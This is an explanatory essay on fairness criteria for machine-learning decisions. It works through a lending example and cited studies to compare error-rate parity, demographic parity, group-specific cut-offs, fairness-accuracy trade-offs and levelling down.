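Long himself objects that equal false positive rates don't show whether anyone faced a greater risk of error because of their group. A person whom the system wrongly flags can complain about the mistake, but the group's rate doesn't prove discrimination, partly because it depends on who else is in the group. If another 200 people from group A applied for loans and all scored 0.2, the lender would refuse them, and 160 would have defaulted. A's false positive rate would fall from 64% to 47%, although nothing had changed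 for the original applicants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and costs of error in each group. If an excessive bail demand hurts poor defendants more, a court should use a different threshold for them. This reasoning can justify different thresholds without making equal error rates the goal.

A defender of equal error rates can reply that the lender's rule is hard on creditworthy people in B even if it treats equal scores equally. Of the 440 people in B who would repay, 80 score 0.2, compared with 40 of the 560 in A. Grant, whose view the Stanford entry also describes, calls this sort of problem evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so the reliable borrowers among them find it harder to prove their reliability. Whether this is unfair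 depends on whether people have a claim to equal treatment based on facts about them that the lender cannot see. Grant assumes they do, while Long assumes they don't.

Lazar and Stone's argument leads to a somewhat different target. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for other people. They argue that using such a model reinforces unjust social structures, especially when earlier injustice caused the poor performance. The lender's decisions are 68% accurate in both groups, so they would not count as unfair on that measure, even though their error rates differ between the groups. When a model is unfair in this sense, the natural response is to collect better information about the disadvantaged group, which is usually more attractive than making worse decisions about everyone else.

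Which errors matter also depends on the decision. If COMPAS allocated helpful services instead of jail, a false positive would usually benefit the defendant. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) describes an auditing toolkit, Aequitas, that follows this reasoning. Aequitas compares groups' false positive rates when a system punishes people, and their false negative rates when it helps them. Leben objects that this ignores inequality in undeserved benefits. A court could put the public at risk by mistakenly freeing many more dangerous white prisoners than dangerous black prisoners, and still pass the audit.

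*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we should judge algorithms by the standards we apply to ordinary discrimination in hiring. It suggests, more tentatively, that when base rates differ, it can be right to equalise false positive or false negative rates even if this makes calibration worse. That seems reasonable in particular cases, provided there is reason to think that equal rates would help in those cases.

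### Demographic parity and unjust causes

The standard objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect predictor would fail it when base rates differ between groups. But the difference in base rates may itself result from injustice.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines when equal selection rates are morally justified. It builds on the two worldviews of Friedler and colleagues, but uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between people's innate potential and the abilities they have developed by the time someone judges them. Two people might have the same natural talent for sales, but one attended a better school and had parents who could arrange an internship. Hertweck and colleagues call the effect of such circumstances "life's bias", which may or may not be unjust. A company's recruitment process can then add measurement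 bias, for example if CVs understate one group's abilities.

Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" for both potential and present abilities, but someone can believe that groups have equal potential without believing that their present abilities are equal. If women and men have equal potential but gender stereotypes have held women back, a company that hires equal shares of both is correcting for an injustice rather than a flaw in its tests.

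This suggests the rule that a system should satisfy demographic parity if and only if unjust social differences or measurement errors caused the gap between groups. Hertweck and colleagues find this the most natural moral reading of the earlier arguments, but use two counterexamples to reject it as a universal rule. They conclude that the history of a gap alone cannot determine whether a system should satisfy demographic parity.

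The lending example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose again that discrimination by employers explains the entire gap in repayment. The lender could reach parity by approving another 200 people in B who scored 0.2. But 160 of them would default, and if a default ruins a borrower's credit, most of the 200 would be worse off. The people harmed by the discrimination deserve compensation, but a loan they can't repay is a bad way to provide it. Parity can also be appropriate when nobody has acted unjustly. A city choosing members for a citizens' panel might want to select the same share of residents from each of two neighbourhoods because residents of both have the same claim to take part.

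Another moral question is who should bear the burden of an injustice. Leben compares several theories of distributive justice. Under the libertarian theory, a classifier must avoid enlarging existing inequality but doesn't have to correct it, so the gap in error rates between groups should not exceed the gap in base rates. The lender meets this standard for true positive rates, where the gap is 11 points compared with 12 for base rates, but not for false positive rates, where the gap is 21 points.

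A theory based on desert would require comparing selection rates only among people with similar records of effort or other legitimate qualifications. This avoids rewarding people for their parents' education, but someone has to decide which features reflect effort. Leben suggests prior convictions as a legitimate factor in predicting crime, though convictions also depend on where police patrol.

### Should consequences decide?

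Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues are more sceptical of all parity criteria. They think designers should judge a policy by its consequences, and that equal group statistics are a poor guide to those consequences. Hedden summarises one of their arguments, that a policy should treat marginal cases alike, so the least promising woman a college admits should be exactly as promising as the least promising man it admits. Error rates can hide whether this is true, because they also depend on people far from the cut-off. In Hedden's rooms, the algorithm treats marginal cases identically, yet the error rates differ.

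On this view, the lender must count effects on borrowers as well as its profit. Lending to the 200 extra people in B would cost 200 in total, and 40 of them would repay. If only borrowers who repay benefit, and defaulting does the others no further harm, each repaid loan would have to be worth at least 5 to the borrower for the policy to break even. If it were worth more, the lender should approve all 400 people in B who scored 0.2, not just the 200 needed for parity. Equal approval rates are therefore the wrong target whether a repaid loan is worth more or less than 5. Evidence that credit is especially valuable to people with few savings, for example, would support lending more to B.

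This approach makes trade-offs explicit, but someone has to decide whose welfare counts and how to compare a defendant's month in jail with a victim's injury. Adding up benefits can also justify serious harm to a few people if it helps enough others. A designer can respond by giving some harms more weight, as criminal courts do when they treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. Leben distinguishes utilitarians, who want the largest total, from prioritarians, who on his definition want the worst-off person to do as well as possible. Both judge by consequences, but they could recommend very different lending rules.

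Others think such consequences are not enough. Hinsch argues that selection procedures should also impose proportionate burdens on individuals and be compatible with a just overall distribution in society. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that most fairness criteria equalise some form of accuracy and miss the point of equality, and proposes relational equality instead, the idea that people should be able to live together as equals. On that view, a tool that made a minority feel permanently under suspicion could be objectionable even if it reduced crime and made mistakes about everyone equally often. This ideal is hard to turn into a number that a designer can use, which may be a reason not to expect a number to capture all of fairness.

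### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023) tries to reconcile equal error rates with predictive parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes matching people from different groups who are similar in every respect except group membership, then checking both criteria among the matched people.

Suppose an applicant's score captures everything relevant on the form. Matching people by score gives 200 pairs at 0.2, 400 at 0.5 and 200 at 0.8. Half of the matched people in each group repay, so the base rates are equal. The lender's decisions haven't changed, but all the gaps between the matched groups disappear. The lender approves 75% of each group, with a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 60% and a predictive value of 60% in both.

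This helps show whether the lender treats similar people differently. But any rule that depends only on the score will pass the test in this example. The comparison also leaves out 200 people in A who scored 0.8 and 200 in B who scored 0.2, because they have no match in the other group. If discrimination lowered those scores in B, the test excludes the people who show the effects of that discrimination. In Hedden's example there would be nobody to compare, since no coin in room A has the same label as one in room B.

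Critics also question whether people can be alike in everything except race or sex. Matching people on income, for example, assumes that income is separate from race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whom the Stanford entry discusses, consider a hiring algorithm that favours mathematics graduates. They argue that because society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, having studied mathematics is part of what it means socially to be male. If so, comparing male and female mathematics graduates ignores part of the effect of sex. Even a designer who rejects this theory of sex has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate before looking for matches, and much of the dispute is about that decision.

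### Three choices behind a criterion

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connects fairness criteria to philosophical theories in order to reveal the moral choices inside them. A framework that Baumann developed with Hertweck, Loi and Heitz reads each criterion as an answer to three questions: what counts as a benefit, who has an equal claim to it, and which pattern of benefits is just. The pattern could be equality, priority for the worst-off, or a minimum for everyone. If U is the benefit and J is the fact that gives someone a claim to it, designers compare the average benefit in each group:

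E(U | J = j, G = g)

For equal opportunity, the benefit is getting a loan, so U is 1 for people who get one and 0 for everyone else. Only people who would repay have a claim to the benefit. The pattern is equality, which means that the average U among people who would repay should be the same in both groups. The lender violates it because the average is 0.929 in A and 0.818 in B.

What the lender should do depends on which pattern of distribution justice requires. If justice required only that at least 80% of creditworthy people in each group got a loan, the lender would already meet the target. If it required priority for the worst-off, the lender should raise the share of creditworthy people in B who get loans as far as possible, even if A's share rose too. On its own, this rule would mean approving everyone, so it would need a limit on the lender's losses. Refusing more people in A would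 make the two shares more equal, but it would not help to meet either of these requirements.

Demographic parity uses the same benefit and the same pattern but gives every applicant an equal claim, so the average benefit is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Someone who thinks that people who would default have no claim to a loan will reject this criterion. Another critic might accept that everyone has an equal claim but deny that every loan is a benefit. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default costs the borrower 1, and a refusal is worth 0. The average benefit is then 0.24 in A and 0.12 in B. If the lender equalises approval rates by lending to 200 more people in B who scored 0.2, 40 of them gain and 160 lose. B's average falls to zero, and the gap between the groups doubles to 0.24.

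The framework fits predictive parity less naturally. Predictive parity compares the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay, so repayment would have to be the benefit, and approval would have to be what gives someone a claim to it. But the lender doesn't distribute repayment. Predictive parity makes more sense as a requirement on the evidence the lender uses, and we can't use a theory about distributing benefits to decide how much weight that requirement should have against the others.

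## How a fairness constraint changes the best classifier

Many rules can satisfy the same fairness criterion. A lender that refuses everyone has equal approval rates and equal error rates across groups, and so does one that lends by lottery. A lender that wants to make money will look for the most profitable rule that meets its criterion. For the main criteria, that rule gives each group its own cut-off.

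### Putting a price on the gap

Let n_g(s) be the number of applicants in group g who score s, and d_g(s) the share of them whom the lender approves. A loan to someone who scores s earns 5s − 2 on average, so

profit = Σ n_A(s) d_A(s) (5s − 2) + Σ n_B(s) d_B(s) (5s − 2)

where each sum runs over the three scores. With no constraint, the lender approves everyone for whom 5s − 2 is positive. That puts the cut-off at 0.4 in both groups and earns 1,600.

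Because the groups are the same size, demographic parity requires the lender to approve as many people in A as in B. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on breaking the condition. Imagine that the lender pays a charge of λ for every approval in A and receives a subsidy of λ for every approval in B. It then maximises

Σ n_A(s) d_A(s) (5s − 2 − λ) + Σ n_B(s) d_B(s) (5s − 2 + λ)

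which means approving people in A who score above (2 + λ)/5 and people in B who score above (2 − λ)/5. If the lender approves equal numbers, the charges and subsidies cancel and the adjusted profit equals the real one. So if the best rule at some λ also approves equal numbers, no other rule with equal numbers can earn more.

The right value of λ here is 0.5, which gives cut-offs of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. At a lower value the lender would still approve 800 people in A, and at a higher one only 400. At 0.5 the lender is indifferent about the 400 people in A who score 0.5, so it can approve 200 of them by lottery and refuse the rest. Both groups then have 600 approvals. Nobody in B scores between 0.3 and 0.4, so B's decisions don't change. The lender earns 900 from A and 600 from B, 1,500 in total.

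The multiplier also gives the cost of partial fairness. Each extra approval the lender is allowed to make in A is worth 0.5, so each percentage point of the gap in approval rates is worth 5, and the full 20 points are worth 100.

Equal opportunity works in a similar way, except that the price applies to approvals of people who will repay. With a price of μ on the gap in true positive rates, the lender approves someone in A if

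5s − 2 − μs/560 > 0

and someone in B if

5s − 2 + μs/440 > 0

because there are 560 good borrowers in A and 440 in B. The solution is μ = 560, with cut-offs of 0.5 for A and 0.32 for B. The lender refuses about 124 of the people in A who score 0.5, which lowers A's true positive rate to B's 81.8%, and earns about 1,538.

Requiring equal error rates adds two constraints, one for each rate, and each has its own Lagrange multiplier. The most profitable rule that meets both constraints is the one described earlier for calibrated scores. It refuses 83 people in group A who score 0.5 and approves 79 in group B who score 0.2.

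| Constraint | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Profit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1,600 | 68% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.5, with a lottery | 0.32 | 1,538 | 68% |
| Demographic parity | 0.5, with a lottery | 0.3 | 1,500 | 68% |
| Equal error rates | 0.5, with a lottery | 0.2, with a lottery | 1,479 | 65.6% |

### Where the result comes from

Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to turn an existing score into decisions that satisfy equal opportunity, using one cut-off per group. They also found that equal error rates can be harder to achieve, because both groups must have the same true and false positive rates. As a group's cut-off moves, these two rates trace out a curve. If one group's curve is lower at the point the lender chooses, the lender has to make some decisions about the other group at random, to worsen its error rates until they match. The group that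 the score predicts worst therefore limits performance for everyone, which Hardt and colleagues see as a reason for decision-makers to collect better information about it.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that group-specific cut-offs are optimal for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates. Their proof shows that swapping approvals and refusals within a group can improve any other rule. The same idea works for equal opportunity. Suppose the lender approves four people in A who score 0.2 and refuses one who scores 0.8. Reversing those five decisions leaves the expected number of approved repayers at 0.8, so the true positive rate stays the same, but the lender gains 6.

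The version with a penalty for unfairness comes from Menon and Williamson (2017), who used it in *The cost of fairness in classification* to find the best rule when a designer wants only partial fairness. They proved that the correction to the cut-off is additive for demographic parity and multiplicative for equal opportunity, as in the formulas above. They also proved that each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before, when fairness is measured as a difference in rates. This makes sense because reclassifying the people closest to the cut-off reduces accuracy least, so they are reclassified first.

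How far a group's cut-off moves also depends on the group's size. In the formulas in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026), the correction for demographic parity is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. If B had half as many applicants as A, its cut-off would move twice as far as A's.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how such constraints would affect public safety in Broward County. They trained their own model on 3,377 defendants to predict arrests for violent crime, then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Compared with the safest rule, demographic parity raised violent reoffending among released defendants by an estimated 9%, and equal false positive rates raised it by an estimated 7%. About one in six of the people detained under demographic parity were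 low-risk defendants whom the safest rule would have released.

But the single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think a single cut-off also expresses a kind of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. A lender or court therefore has to give up either a common standard or equal group rates, unless the distribution of scores happens to allow both.

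### The frontier for other criteria

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend these results to a much wider class of criteria. They use Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz's framework, in which a fairness score depends on the average benefit in each group. They prove that the Pareto frontier consists entirely of group-specific threshold rules for any such score, whichever pattern of benefits it treats as just.

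Some of these rules select people with lower scores over people with higher ones. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and hurts others. Suppose again that a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms the borrower by 1, so a loan to someone who scores s has an average benefit of 2s − 1. Under the lender's original rule, the average benefit is 0.24 in A and 0.12 in B. The lender already lends to everyone in B who can expect to gain, so it cannot raise B's average and can equalise the two only by lowering A's.

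The cheapest way for the lender to close the gap is to approve the 200 people in A who score 0.2. They can expect to lose 120 in total, which is enough to close the gap, and the lender loses 200. Refusing 200 people in A who score 0.8 would cost the lender 400. The most profitable rule with equal benefits therefore approves everyone in A. If the gap were larger, the cheapest next step would be to refuse people in A who score 0.8 while still lending to those who score 0.2.

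Wilms and Heitz found the same pattern in a simulated population. When they allowed only a small gap in average benefit, the best rule for one group approved people below a cut-off and refused those above it. This happened over most of the frontier. Such rules are never optimal for approval rates or true positive rates, which count every approval as equally beneficial, but earlier work found them under predictive parity. A designer who gets such a rule should probably reconsider the fairness score rather than use the rule.

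The frontier's position depends on the values assigned to decisions and on how scores are distributed in each group. An auditor can estimate it without a good prediction for any particular person. In the lender's case, the table of scores is enough. Sharma and colleagues have developed a way to estimate the frontier from probabilities and group labels alone. On real datasets, none of the other methods they tested beat their estimated bound, except where one of those methods was estimating a different bound.

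Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equal error rates, which constrain two. It also assumes that a decision has the same value for everyone in a group who has the same outcome. For two such borrowers, a loan that saves one's business counts the same as a loan that pays for the other's holiday.

### Correcting the data, the training or the decisions

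Designers can pursue a fairness target at three stages. Before training, they can alter the data, for example by giving more weight to people in B who repaid. During training, they can add a penalty to the model's objective, such as the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. After training, they can change the cut-offs without changing the model.

Wilms and Heitz argue that these methods should all tend towards the same decisions. A given set of features has only one trade-off frontier, and the decision rules on it are group-specific cut-offs. A method that searches well for a good trade-off should therefore end up close to such cut-offs, as far as the model's structure allows.

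This can happen even if the model never sees anyone's group. Menon and Williamson's formula explains why. Suppose the lender can't use group membership, but the rest of the form implies that an applicant belongs to A with probability q. With a price of λ on the gap in approval rates, the best cut-off for that applicant is

(2 + λ(2q − 1))/5

When the fairness constraint has a weight of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5 for someone who is certainly in A, 0.3 for someone who is certainly in B, and 0.46 for someone with an 80% chance of being in A. The more accurately group membership can be predicted from the form, the closer the rule comes to having a separate cut-off for each group.

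Wilms and Heitz observed this in a standard dataset of US incomes. They ran an existing algorithm that balances accuracy against the gap in selection rates during training, without giving it the protected attribute. When the allowed gap was small, its decisions approximated a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other. They call this single example anecdotal, but it raises the difficult legal question of whether a court that considers separate cut-offs discriminatory should also object to a model that has learned to approximate them.

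The choice of stage still matters in practice, because real models fall short of the frontier in different ways. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares the options. Changing cut-offs after training takes little compute, and a company can do it again whenever its policy changes, but it often loses more accuracy than necessary. Building fairness into training usually gives a better trade-off, but the company must then retrain the model every time the target changes, which may be too expensive for a large model.

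That is consistent with the proof that separate cut-offs are optimal, because the proof assumes the best possible score. A real model is an approximation trained for some other purpose. Hardt and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal score gives nearly optimal decisions after adjustment for equal error rates or equal opportunity, but there is no such guarantee for a poor score. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore prepare the model for later adjustment. Their training method moves the model's internal features for each person towards the decision boundary of the fairest version of the model, which they show makes later changes more efficient. On real datasets, the adjusted models did about as well as models trained for a specific target, and sometimes better.

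### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A constraint removes options, so it can never improve the best result the lender can achieve on whatever it is maximising. Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy, as people often claim on this basis, depends on what the lender maximises and how it measures success. In the table of constrained rules, demographic parity lowers the lender's profit by 100 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because an applicant who scores 0.5 is profitable on average, while either prediction about that applicant is equally likely to be wrong.

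The loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint also depends on the population. Menon and Williamson show that a constraint has little or no effect on accuracy when the features that predict the outcome are poor predictors of group membership, but that a large loss is unavoidable when the outcome and group membership are closely aligned.

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that treating fairness and accuracy as opposing goals is a modelling choice, and that phrases like "the cost of fairness" suggest that only fairness needs a justification. One could equally speak of "the cost of accuracy". Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose title contains "the cost of fairness", also have a section on the cost of public safety. Cooper and Abrams's complaint about language is fair, but a lender choosing between two rules still needs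 to know how much each one earns.

A more serious problem is that researchers usually measure accuracy against the recorded label, so if the records are biased against a group, a model that corrects the bias will seem less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, demonstrated this with simulated labels, including some for the COMPAS data. They created unbiased labels that were independent of group membership, then corrupted them. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, but more accurate when measured against the original ones. Wick and colleagues say that this result depends on their assumption that the groups are equal, and that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy where the groups really differ.

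Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a related result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In one of their examples, two thirds of the people whom the best classifier would accept are truly qualified, so of every nine such people in group B, six are qualified and three are not. The training data are missing two thirds of B's qualified people, which leaves two qualified and three unqualified. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects everyone in B.

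An equal opportunity constraint can prevent this. A classifier that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject every qualified person in A as well, which would cause many errors if A is large. The best classifier satisfies the constraint even on the distorted data, because removing qualified people at random doesn't change the share of them it accepts. Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained model recovers this classifier exactly, given enough data. The constraint also works if the records label some of B's qualified people as unqualified. Requiring equal error rates is less reliable in that case, because when the best classifier accepts a mislabelled person, that counts as a false positive.

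The result assumes that the groups truly have equal base rates and equal error rates, that the labels are not too noisy, and that A is large enough. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.

In the lending example, the relative size of the groups can determine whether demographic parity raises or lowers the lender's true profit. Suppose that B's 120 late payers, who are recorded as defaulters, all scored 0.2, and that their loans earned as much as any other repaid loan. Half of the people in B with that score then repay, so lending to another 200 of them would earn 100, although the lender would expect to lose 200 based on the records. If the groups are equal in size, the lender achieves parity by refusing 200 people in A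 instead, because the expected cost is only 100. Its true profit also falls by 100. If A had 3,000 applicants, the lender would have to refuse 600 of them to achieve parity this way, at a cost of 300. It would instead approve 200 more people in B, expecting to lose 200, and would gain 100.

When labels are biased, a fairness constraint can improve decisions, but it won't always do so. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares models trained on data with different flaws and finds that biased labels harm fairness considerably more than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group, mainly by lowering that group's true positive rate. Even when the bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data entirely gave fairer results than including its mislabelled members. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) builds on Wick and colleagues' argument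 that accuracy on biased test labels is a biased measurement, and uses a causal method to correct the data before training.

In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) goes further, arguing that every output variable is a stand-in for what a decision-maker cares about, so there can be no general trade-off, only disagreement about which measure of accuracy to use. An employer may predict very accurately how similar applicants are to its current staff and still choose the wrong people. The argument is sound against anyone who treats the recorded label as the truth, but it doesn't show that the conflict disappears once the label is right. If the lender's repayment records are correct, demographic parity costs it 100 however carefully it defines success.

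Criteria such as equal error rates can conflict with accuracy. They require the groups to have the same rates, and a designer can achieve this by making worse decisions about the group for which the model works better. Cofone is therefore mistaken to claim that these criteria cannot conflict with accuracy because they are themselves about accuracy.

The dispute also affects how to read the estimates from Broward County. The estimated 9% increase is in arrests for violent crime, not in violent crime itself. If the police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones for the same offence, the estimate overstates how much detaining equal shares of both groups would increase violent crime. If they are equally likely to arrest both, the estimate may be about right.

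### Less discriminatory alternatives

Everything so far concerns the best rule available, but many real systems fall short of the frontier and could become fairer without performing worse. Suppose that group A's loans are as before, while in B a careless loan officer approves 150 people who score 0.8, 350 who score 0.5 and 100 who score 0.2. Approving the 600 highest-scoring applicants in B instead would increase the lender's earnings in B from 375 to 600 and raise B's true positive rate from 72% to 82%, halving the gap with A.

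A less discriminatory alternative is a system that is fairer than the current one and serves the decision-maker's goal equally well. Wilms and Heitz connect the idea to discrimination cases, in which one question is whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. The distance between a system and the frontier helps answer this question because it shows how much room there was for improvement. In their experiment on US incomes, the algorithm that balanced fairness during training was inside the frontier even at its most accurate setting, because it applied a blurred cut-off instead of a sharp one. They also describe a method by Cen and colleagues (2025) for auditors who have only test data and a small part of the training data. The auditor uses estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data to judge whether a better alternative is likely to exist.

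Large improvements may be available in public administration. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies property tax in the United States, where local assessors estimate each home's value and tax it in proportion. Assessors have much less information than buyers, so their estimates tend towards the local average. If they value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays 50% too much tax and the other owner pays 10% too little. Non-white Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes, so they are overtaxed more often.

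Smith and colleagues used data on 26 million sales, covering 95% of US counties, to simulate better assessments. Adding property features improved accuracy in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Adding public census data would improve both in hundreds of counties. Assessors had plenty of room to improve, since only 16% of offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models. The most common reason for not using them was a belief that current methods worked just as well.

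Fairness in that study means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay the same share of their home's value in tax. A perfect assessment would achieve this, but the study found that improving accuracy does not guarantee improving fairness. For example, a model that corrected only the valuations of cheap homes that assessors had undervalued would be more accurate but would make the tax less fair.

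New information can also move the frontier. If the lender collected the bank statements described earlier, it could rescore everyone at 0.5 as either 0.2 or 0.8, and its profit without a constraint would rise from 1,600 to 2,000. Demographic parity would then cost 200 instead of 100, because the lender would have to approve 200 people in B whom it now knew to be risky. But with parity the lender would still earn 1,800, more than it earns today with unequal approval rates.

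The rules on the frontier generally use different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may forbid, so the best permitted alternative may be less profitable or less fair than the frontier suggests. The search for alternatives also depends on the lender's records. Judged by recorded repayments, the lender's original rule is on the frontier and has no less discriminatory alternative. But if B's late payers were as profitable as in the example above, lending to 200 more people in B who score 0.2 would be a less discriminatory alternative.

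## Who gains and who loses under a fairness constraint

Demographic parity costs the lender 100. The most profitable rule that satisfies it also levels down, because it refuses 200 more people in A, about half of whom would have repaid, without giving anyone in B a loan they would not have had anyway.

This can happen even if the lender wishes nobody any harm. Demographic parity allows any approval rate from 0% to 100% as long as both groups have the same one, and the lender chooses the rate that costs it least. Refusing someone in A who scored 0.5 gives up an expected profit of 0.5, while approving someone in B who scored 0.2 has an expected loss of 1. If the 400 people in B who scored 0.2 had scored 0.35 instead, each loan to them would have lost only 0.25, and the lender would have closed the gap by approving 200 of them. Real scores usually take many values, so some people in A are just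 above the cut-off and some in B are just below it. The cheapest rule then refuses a few more people in A and approves a few more in B.

### When the number of loans is fixed

Now suppose the lender must make exactly 1,400 loans, perhaps because a public fund pays for that many. Without a fairness constraint, it would approve the same people as before, 800 in A and 600 in B. Under demographic parity it must approve 700 in each, so 100 people in A who scored 0.5 lose their loans and 100 people in B who scored 0.2 get them. The lender earns 1,450. It would have earned 1,500 by levelling down, but then it would have made fewer than the required 1,400 loans.

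Group B now has 100 more loans, but about 80 of the new borrowers will default. If a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms the borrower by 1, the new borrowers in B lose about 60 in total. The 100 people in A who lost their loans would have broken even on average. On this measure, B would have been better off if the lender had levelled down, which would have left B unaffected.

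A fixed number of selections matters more when being selected benefits everyone who is chosen. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) compare job interviews with medical diagnosis. If an employer can interview only a few people, wrongly rejecting a candidate from one group opens a place for someone from another. But if a hospital misses a disease in one group of patients, patients in other groups gain nothing.

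### Levelling down in practice

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is common in the field and rarely justified. They use the term broadly, for any loss to the better-off group that is not needed to help the worse-off group, even if the worse-off group gains from another part of the same change.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can reclassify some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with those about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, the hospital could still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. That would satisfy equal opportunity,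 but more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

Designers may not notice that a fairness constraint has made one group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that the constraints raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. Reports usually give only the gap between the groups, so readers cannot tell how much of the narrowing came from making people worse off.

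How often the disadvantaged group gains seems to depend on the kind of data. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an image recognition study by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern in tables of personal data like the lender's. In 256 comparisons, covering eight methods on 32 prediction tasks, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%.

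Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which is a little strong, because the number of people a model can select isn't fixed in these tasks. They avoided most of the loss by applying the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the advantaged group kept its benefits, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. However, they count every favourable prediction as a benefit, even a mistaken one, which makes sense for a job interview but not for a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

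Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how it delivers housing ads so that the people who see an ad have roughly the same mix of sexes and races as the people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system with 36 pairs of identical ads, running one ad in each pair with the system and one without. The system made audiences more balanced, but it also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less.

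Under the settlement, balance is measured by views of an ad, not by how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. So the losses came from Meta's design, and balance was possible without them. Baumann had simulated a similar problem and found that requiring the platform to show as many ads as before prevented levelling down, but the settlement doesn't require this.

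### Constraints that harm the people they should protect

A fixed total does not always protect people, for example in diabetes screening. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses health survey data on about 18,000 Americans to predict who has diabetes. Earlier research suggests that screening usually benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%, while for people at lower risk the cost and inconvenience outweigh the benefit. If doctors applied that cut-off to everyone, they would screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients, or about 85% overall.

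Suppose a health authority demands equal screening rates and keeps the overall rate at 85%. The cut-off for White patients falls from 1.5% to about 1%, and the cut-off for Asian patients rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Everyone whose screening decision changes can expect to be worse off. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% now have tests that they would be better off without, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% miss tests that would help them.

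Requiring equal false negative rates causes much the same problem as requiring equal screening rates. Few people would ask for equal screening rates when they know that risks differ, but equal false negative rates are a common demand in medicine. With a single cut-off, screening misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. To make both rates 0.7%, the authority could set the cut-off at 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients would again get tests of little value, and Asian patients would miss useful ones.

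Leaving race out of the model does not help either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model without it underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that would benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would be screened unnecessarily. They accept that using race in medicine might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences, and that some people might think this outweighs the benefits. They also assume that 1.5% is the right cut-off for every group. If a late diagnosis did more harm in one group, for instance because its members had worse access to treatment, a lower cut-off for that group would be justified, though that would not make equal rates the right target.

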